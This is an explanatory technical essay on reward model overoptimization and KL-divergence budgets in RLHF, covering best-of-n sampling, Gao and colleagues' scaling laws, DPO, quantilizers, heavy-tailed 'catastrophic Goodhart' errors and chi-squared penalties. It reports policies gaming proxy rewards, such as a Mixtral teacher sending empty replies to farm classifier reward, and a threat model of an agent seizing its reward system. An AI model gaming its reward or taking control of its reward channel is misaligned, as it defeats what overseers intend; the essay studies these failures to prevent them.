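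The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the score that represents what people really want. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. One response is a KL budget, which limits how far the model may diverge from the reference model during a training run.

### Where a reward model can be trusted

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, most of which come from the reference model or similar models. Stiennon and colleagues point out that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of summaries. Its training does not determine the scores it gives to other kinds of text.

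In an example from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers wrote two replies to a question about US presidential elections. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, and the other gave a confident explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the second much higher. Their training data contained only model-written text, which may explain why they scored a human-written reply so inaccurately.

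A reward model's errors on text similar to its training data also matter, because training favors outputs that the reward model overrates. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy can exploit this bias toward length by writing longer summaries to earn more reward.

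Bai and colleagues also used a simple test to detect when a reward model fails. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's score fell below the first's. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both models share, so close agreement does not prove quality.

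In the same runs, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues explain that for small changes to the policy, reward changes linearly with the size of the change, because the starting policy had not been optimised for that reward, while KL divergence grows with the square of the size. Researchers therefore often plot reward against d = √D(π||π_ref).

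### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling optimises a proxy without any training. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses it to explain why KL divergence is a natural measure of the amount of optimisation. If we sample responses until one falls in a chosen set, such as the set of correct answers, the divergence from the reference model is −ln of the set's probability under that model. Accepting only the top 1% of responses therefore gives a divergence of 4.6 nats.

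Best-of-n is a softer version of the same selection. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

D = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ ln u ] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses E[ln u] = −1/n. The table's two reward columns assume that proxy rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

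| n | KL (nats) | Average proxy gain | Highest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

Best-of-n comes close to the best possible proxy reward for its divergence, but each further nat requires about e times as many samples.

For years researchers treated the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is an upper bound. If a model gives a right and a wrong answer equally often, best-of-n can at most remove the wrong one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when no two responses tie and repeated samples are rare. If no response has a probability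 above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹. This condition usually holds for long replies but often fails for short answers. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the upper bound to rewards that give several responses the same score. Recent work such as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the divergence as "at most" the formula's value.

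The gold reward of best-of-n can be estimated from one stored set of N responses, without drawing n new ones each time. If the responses are ranked from worst to best by the proxy, the response of rank i has the highest proxy reward in a random subset of size n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. For N = 4 and n = 2, the four probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The sum of the gold rewards weighted by these probabilities is the average over all subsets of size n.

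### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of how gold reward rises and falls with KL divergence. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and tracked the gold model's score. As Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward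 model to capture fully.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows the effect on a single question. From 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, however. From 30,000 responses, the proxy picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want.

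Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed two simple curves. Each method has its own pair of fitted constants, which Gao and colleagues call α and β. They are written here as a and b to avoid confusion with the unrelated penalty coefficient β.

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

PPO: R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d)

R is the gain over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Its slope is a − 2b·d for best-of-n and a − b − b·ln d for PPO. Setting the slope to zero gives the following values at the peak.

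| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Since KL is d², best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, and PPO at e², or about 7.4, times. As an illustration, if a = 1 for both methods and b is 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for PPO, best-of-n peaks at 6.3 nats with a gain of 1.25, and PPO at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. If a better proxy cut both values of b by a quarter, the peaks would move to 11 and 106 nats. PPO's peak is so sensitive to b that a KL budget that suits one reward model may be far too large or too small for another.

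Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, so the evidence for it is unusually strong. The PPO curve cannot hold for very small changes, since its slope is infinite at d = 0. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new curve extrapolated much worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly linearly with d.

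### What the coefficients depend on

For both methods, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With PPO, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, so the curves differed mainly in b. With best-of-n, a also changed smoothly with size.

Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons also raised the gold reward, though the coefficients showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but training for one pass over four times as many improved it substantially.

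Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes they tested. The larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

They suggest a separate cause for each coefficient. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

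Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of error makes the proxy overestimate the gain and lowers a, but it can't by itself make the gold reward fall with more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. On this account, b measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar text, and larger proxies fail less.

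A proxy can also be so bad that optimizing it never raises the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy scored surface features of the text. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed near zero. In terms of the curves, *a* was close to zero, and no KL budget would have produced a real gain.

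Training new reward models on fresh comparisons during a run can extend the useful range. If a developer does this k times, using the current policy's responses each time, each round covers a distance of only d/k. Gao and colleagues calculate that the PPO curve then gains b·d·ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Its peak would be k times as high and k times as far away. These assumptions are optimistic, and the experiment did not test them. Retraining also does not reduce the noise that lowers a.

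### The explicit penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs. They varied it in experiments with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, a larger penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much like stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence.

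The first half of this result is unsurprising because the tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence from the reference model. A penalty that brings a policy closer to that distribution should therefore raise the proxy reward. The increase can come from errors in the proxy rather than from better outputs, and in this experiment apparently all of it did.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They mostly used default settings for PPO and had seen some evidence that the finding "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, so the runs without a reference penalty were still partly constrained. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. That contradicts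 Gao and colleagues' measurements, but it could still be true with different hyperparameters.

Bai and colleagues also thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They set its coefficient to 0.001, and their divergences were typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1.

KL divergence is still relevant despite these results. Hubinger and colleagues note that stopping at a KL threshold is also a form of KL regularisation. They add that if a penalised policy has more proxy reward than an unpenalised one at the same divergence, the two policies must differ, so they may behave differently in ways that the gold score does not capture. In practice, a penalty, or a controller that adjusts β, lets training continue at a chosen KL divergence instead of moving past it.

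### Nats spent by different methods are not comparable

In the same experiments, PPO reached its peak and then declined at much higher KL divergences than best-of-n did. Best-of-n selects among responses that the reference model already writes, and its divergence grows only with ln n. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

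Part of PPO's divergence has nothing to do with reward. If the reference model makes 20 independent choices in a reply between two equally good wordings, each with equal probability, a policy that always makes the same choices diverges from it by 20·ln 2, or 13.9 nats, with no effect on quality. That is more than the divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal at low KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised.

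KL divergence remains a useful scale within one method. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence, but the two policies would not necessarily be equally good.

PPO and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. Comparing the methods by KL alone would have hidden this, because it makes PPO look merely inefficient. Best-of-n is still hard to beat at small divergences. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly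 because best-of-64 could visit many more pages.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, which uses a logistic loss, with IPO, which uses a squared error, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, testing each at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset, and the resulting win rates stood in for the gold reward.

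As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell under all three losses. Runs with a small β usually did best after a quarter of the data and then deteriorated as the divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate declined little or not at all.

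The PPO curve, d·(a − b·ln d), fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rate rises and then falls as d increases than that either formula is correct.

Overoptimization has a different cause in DPO than in PPO, since the DPO loss can fall while probability moves to responses that no rater has compared. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal case with three possible responses, where one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two responses equal probability, even if almost all of the probability goes to the third. They also trained a small network on a single comparison in a toy environment, and training with each of the three losses moved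 substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Ordinary training statistics give little warning of overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy with which the policy's implied rewards predicted raters' choices had almost no correlation with the win rate, and the loss predicted it no better. Penalizing length did not remove the hump in win rate, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries. Developers using DPO still have to judge samples to choose β and a stopping point.

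### How the budget should grow with the data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposes one. If the budget is K nats and the proxy learned from M comparisons, the achievable gold reward grows roughly as

√( min( K, ln M ) )

The dependence on K follows from a bound on any policy's gain. For every β, a policy's penalised reward is at most β·ln Z, the value that the tilted distribution attains. Measure rewards from their average under the reference model, and suppose that they are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Then ln Z = σ²/(2β²), so a policy with a divergence of at most K satisfies

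gain ≤ β·K + σ²/(2β)

Because this is true for every β, one can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is β = σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal σ·√(K/2), and

gain ≤ σ·√(2K)

At a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model, fine-tuning can raise the mean reward by at most 4.5 standard deviations, whatever the training method. Mroueh proved this bound for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The condition matters because, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows, heavy-tailed errors in the reward allow unlimited proxy reward within a KL budget, with no gain in true reward.

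The dependence on M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Aouad and colleagues assume that each response is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability p, so about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant. The data contain no information about any other response, whose expected gain is therefore zero. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards, and that gives the second bound:

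gain ≤ σ·√( 2·ln(1 + 2pM) )

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. With a smaller budget, the policy cannot use all the information in the comparisons, and with a larger one it risks optimising the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the budget by only 2.3 nats. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise √(ln M) by about 9%, so once a dataset is large, more data of the same kind helps only a little.

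The rule gives a rate of growth more than a usable number. Nobody can measure p directly, because it is a simplified description of how far comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The paper shows that suitable data and a suitable proxy can achieve a gain of the same form, but with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). For p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, these logarithms are 2.0 and 8.7, so the range of possible budgets is wide.

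The proof relies on other idealised assumptions. The gold rewards of different responses are independent, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about a near-copy of it. The developer chooses all the comparisons before seeing any results. The reference model's choices are unrelated to reward. The proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so its expected reward always equals the expected gold reward. With such a proxy, gains would level off but never fall. The theory therefore explains why data limit the gain, but the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from proxies that are worse than this ideal.

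To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model. They then applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this peak. Reweighting the same responses to approximate the tilted distribution gave nearly identical fits. When a third of the labels were changed to add noise, the share of variation explained was about 95 to 96%.

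Slow, logarithmic growth is well supported. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The square root is less certain, because plain ln M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The gold scores were not normally distributed in the four prompts the researchers examined, so the pattern does not seem to depend on normality.

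These fits describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the rule for K only indirectly. The researchers also selected among the reference model's responses instead of training a policy. PPO diverges much further from the reference model for the same gain, so a budget of ln(pM) nats that suits best-of-n could stop a PPO run long before its peak. A developer can instead find the peak by scoring some of the policy's responses during training with a better judge than the proxy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* does this for 10% of its training samples, using a gold reward model.

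## What a small KL divergence does not guarantee

Overoptimization curves describe averages, but a developer often wants a guarantee about one kind of response, such as instructions for making a poison. Let q be the probability of that kind of response under the reference model and p its probability under the policy. Sorting responses into two groups never raises a KL divergence, so

p·ln( p/q ) + (1 − p)·ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ D(π||π_ref)

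The table gives the largest p that this inequality allows at three KL divergences, and a policy can reach each of these limits.

| Probability under the reference model | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |

A KL divergence of 1 nat allows the probability of a response to rise from one in a million to 9.5%. Rarity gives little protection, because the divergence needed to reach a given probability grows only logarithmically as the original response gets rarer. The table shows the changes a KL budget permits and doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce them. The usual penalty also averages over prompts, so an average of 1 nat permits 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred if the other 99 have none.

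### A cap on the probability ratio

A stricter rule would limit how many times more likely fine-tuning can make any response. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule for software agents in general. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the need for it with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

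Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks actions by their expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top share of a base distribution. If it uses the top 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm can therefore grow at most tenfold, even if the designers never thought of that harm.

The KL divergence of this quantilizer from its base distribution is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy that only has to stay within 2.3 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 20%, but the quantilizer could raise it to at most one in 100,000. Similarly, best-of-n sampling cannot make any response more than n times as likely. At n = 1,000, its divergence is about 5.9 nats and it produces a one-in-a-million response at most 0.1% of the time, while another policy with the same divergence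 could produce it 48% of the time.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution rarely causing harms that the reward ignores. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives the reasoning behind this usual assumption. People who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they should not leave out the mistakes that they often make themselves. If the base distribution often causes a harm that the reward ignores, a tenfold limit on the increase still allows that harm to become very common. The cap also applies to good responses, so a quantilizer cannot make an excellent but very rare answer common.

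### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A small KL divergence may not even limit the average proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are an example.

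Take a proxy reward whose chance of exceeding t is 1/t² under the reference model. One response in 100 million then scores above 10,000. If a policy produces such responses with probability 0.001, they add at least about 10 to its average reward. The divergence is only

0.001·ln( 0.001 / 0.00000001 ) + 0.999·ln( 0.999 / 0.99999999 ) ≈ 0.011 nats

A policy that instead produces responses scoring above a million with probability 0.00001 also raises the average reward by at least about 10, with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same construction works for every heavy-tailed reward. However high the target average reward and however small the KL budget, some policy reaches it within the budget. If rewards were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.011 nats could raise the average by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

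A reference penalty does not help when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, is then infinite for every β. The tilted distribution does not exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum. Responses of limited length cannot have unlimited rewards, but the result applies in practice if rewards are heavy-tailed up to very high values.

Unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes in the meantime, because 99.9% of the policy's responses in the example still follow the reference model's distribution. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy they describe is more useless than catastrophic, since it performs about as well as the reference model. But by the same arithmetic, a tiny KL divergence permits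 a very large expected loss if the damage from rare responses is heavy-tailed.

The penalty works if the true reward v and the error e are independent and both have light tails, as normal distributions do. The optimal policy reweights the reference policy by exp((v + e)/β), which equals exp(v/β) · exp(e/β). Because v and e are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward, which is the same as if training had used v alone. The error adds to the KL divergence but doesn't cancel the gain in true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero.

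To find out which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were roughly normal. The larger model's scores were also roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but ambiguous on random strings. They also used a gradient-guided search to find strings that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for ordinary text, but its log-probability under the Llama model was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward. With the same divergence, a policy could keep only the best of every 600,000 or so ordinary responses.

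These results make the heavy-tailed case unlikely for those two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. They do not show that a KL penalty is sufficient, because the favourable result also requires the proxy's errors to be independent of true reward, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. Without independence, optimisation can fail even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Suppose the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. If the noise is large enough, nearly all the highest proxy scores belong to mediocre responses, and strong optimisation selects those. This kind of dependence could explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models appear light-tailed.

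The heavy-tailed failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1. But bounding a reward can introduce other errors. For example, if a trading agent's reward is clipped profit, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

Methods that don't use KL divergence can fail in the same way. Kwa and colleagues also considered accepting any response whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer that sampled from a very small top share of responses would have the same problem, though its cap would still limit the harm.

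### When the reference model only imitates what people trust

All these arguments take the reference model as the standard of safe behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that developers may trust the people whose behaviour the reference model imitates (the trusted policy, τ), rather than the reference model itself. Imitation training minimises forward KL, which makes D(τ||π_ref) small, and the reference penalty makes D(π||π_ref) small. Keeping both small does not limit D(π||τ), because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

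For example, suppose the demonstrators never insult a student, but the reference model trained to imitate them insults students in 1% of replies. The divergence D(τ||π_ref) is 0.01 nats. A tuned policy that insults students in 10% of replies has a divergence of 0.14 nats from the reference model, which is well within a typical budget, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

How much unwanted behaviour an imitator allows depends on how it handles unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a prior weight to every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and then updates the weights on the data. Any program that imitates people well has a modified version that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues reward. Before the event, both programs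 fit the data equally well, so if the modification takes B extra bits, the modified program keeps at least 2⁻ᴮ times the weight of the original.

When this is added up over all programs, the imitator must assign the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2⁻ᴮ when the event occurs. A policy that switches to that behaviour therefore has a divergence of at most B·ln 2 nats from then on, or about 69 nats at B = 100, no matter how long it runs. The policy can imitate people with almost no KL divergence until something new happens.

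The argument depends on B being small. Cohen and colleagues expect it to be, because "choose the actions that lead to the most reward" is a short instruction, even if carrying it out takes a lot of computation. They also assume that the agent is clever enough to find such actions and that near-maximal reward is dangerous. For example, an agent might take control of the system that issues the reward to secure the highest reward permanently.

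More demonstrations barely help, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The researchers compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### An experiment with Mixtral

No language model is an ideal Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model that had only been pretrained. In a simulated conversation, one copy wrote the student's lines and a second copy, trained with PPO, wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1. The untuned model was the reference. A fixed penalty coefficient had either failed to restrain the policy or prevented it from learning, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed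 a total KL budget for the conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Short turns let the teacher collect more of these scores before the conversation reached its limit of 256 tokens. The teacher used most of its KL budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the reference model assigned high probability to more empty replies, so they added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher learned to do this only some of the time.

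GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untuned model's better than those of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time and better than those of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor total KL divergence, not the average per token.

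They also argue that the policy had moved further from the training data than from the reference model. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to selecting about one conversation in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. This is a guess about the data, but the mechanism is plausible, and MiniLLM's student models exploited the same weakness by repeating strings.

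The experiment does not test the most worrying premise. Silence was simple and earned reward well, but the researchers acknowledge that these two facts were unrelated. The policy also did not wait for an unprecedented event. Ordinary chatbots fit the theory poorly too, because each conversation starts afresh and the switch would add to the KL divergence every time. A long-running agent that sees its own history fits better. If it may diverge by 10 nats at each of 100 steps, its total limit is 1,000 nats, and it could spread a 69-nat switch over several steps.

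A small divergence is reassuring only if the developer has reason to trust the reference. Pretraining data come from many people whom no developer would trust, so a small divergence from that data would offer little reassurance. A developer who has thoroughly tested a supervised fine-tuned model may trust that model, in which case D(π||π_ref) is the relevant quantity. But testing cannot reliably measure one-in-a-million behaviours, and a divergence of one nat can make them common.

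### A pessimistic reference model

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a minimum. Their pessimistic imitator uses only the most plausible explanations of the demonstrations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If silence has a probability of 10%, 5% and 0% under three explanations, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities of all actions can add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person.

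If the true explanation is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. The policy's divergence from the demonstrators, D(π||τ), is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, which ordinary imitation does not guarantee. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the demonstrators would never take, so no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take it.

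Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in it could miss the same explanation. In theory, requests for help become rarer over time, but they may be frequent at first. Staying close to human demonstrators could also limit how far an agent can surpass them.

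Cohen and colleagues do not think total variation would be a better constraint. Total variation measures only how much probability moves, not where it goes. Under a limit of 0.05, a policy can take 5% of the probability away from poor responses and give it all to the response with the highest proxy reward, even if the reference model would never produce that response. A limit on KL divergence prevents this, because a response with zero probability under the reference model must stay at zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely, even when the reference model imitates people perfectly.

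This advantage is smaller for language models, which rarely assign a response a probability of exactly zero. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 5% requires a KL divergence of only 0.49 nats, and raising it from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 5% requires 4.4 nats. A bound on total variation also directly limits how much any behaviour's frequency can change.

### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for a divergence that grows much faster when a rare response becomes common. The chi-squared divergence, another member of the f-divergence family, is

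χ²(π||π_ref) = E[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] − 1, with y drawn from π.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared (χ²) averages the ratio itself, so χ² can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If fine-tuning raises a response's probability from one in a million to 9.5%, the KL divergence is 1 nat but χ² is about 9,000. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.011 nats has a χ² of 100.

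The case for χ² rests on how a reward model's errors carry over from the reference model's responses to the policy's. Let e(y) be the error on response y. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average of |e| under π ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · average of e² under π_ref )

Suppose a reward model is wrong by 10 points on a response that the reference model produces one time in a million, and exact on all others. Its root-mean-square error under the reference model is 0.01, so it looks very accurate in testing. If the policy produces that response 9.5% of the time, the average error is 0.95, which equals the bound. A similar bound based on KL divergence would need further assumptions about how large the errors can get.

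Huang and colleagues add a χ² penalty to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces ln(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref) and clips extreme values. The new loss corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of KL divergence and half of χ². They keep the KL term because a pure χ² penalty can reduce some probabilities to zero, which the derivation of DPO does not allow. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no response more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as it is under the reference model. At β = 0.05, this cap is 21, compared with 485 million under a KL penalty alone.

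An example adapted from the paper shows what the cap does. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, like all the remaining responses. There is a 14% chance that 1,000 comparisons include neither rare response, and a reward model may then mistake the worthless one for the good one. If it does, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. With the combined penalty, the policy gives that response 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99% of the time. Raising β improves the policy under the KL penalty alone, but even at the best value, about 0.15, it still gives worthless responses 6% of the time.

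The general guarantee is that χPO's policy falls short of any other policy in true reward by an amount at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 + χ² for the other policy. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose typical responses appear often enough in the data, but DPO's guarantee depends on whichever policy the data covers worst, out of all those the model could represent.

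This result requires that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the compared responses come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer cannot observe. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, for example when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

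χPO was tested by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is much more tolerant of a small β and of long training. The best results of the two methods are within the margin of error, however, so the experiment does not show that χPO reaches higher quality when DPO is well tuned. The same β is also a stronger constraint in χPO, which kept the model much closer to the reference model in KL divergence. A comparison at equal divergence would say more about the shape of the penalty.

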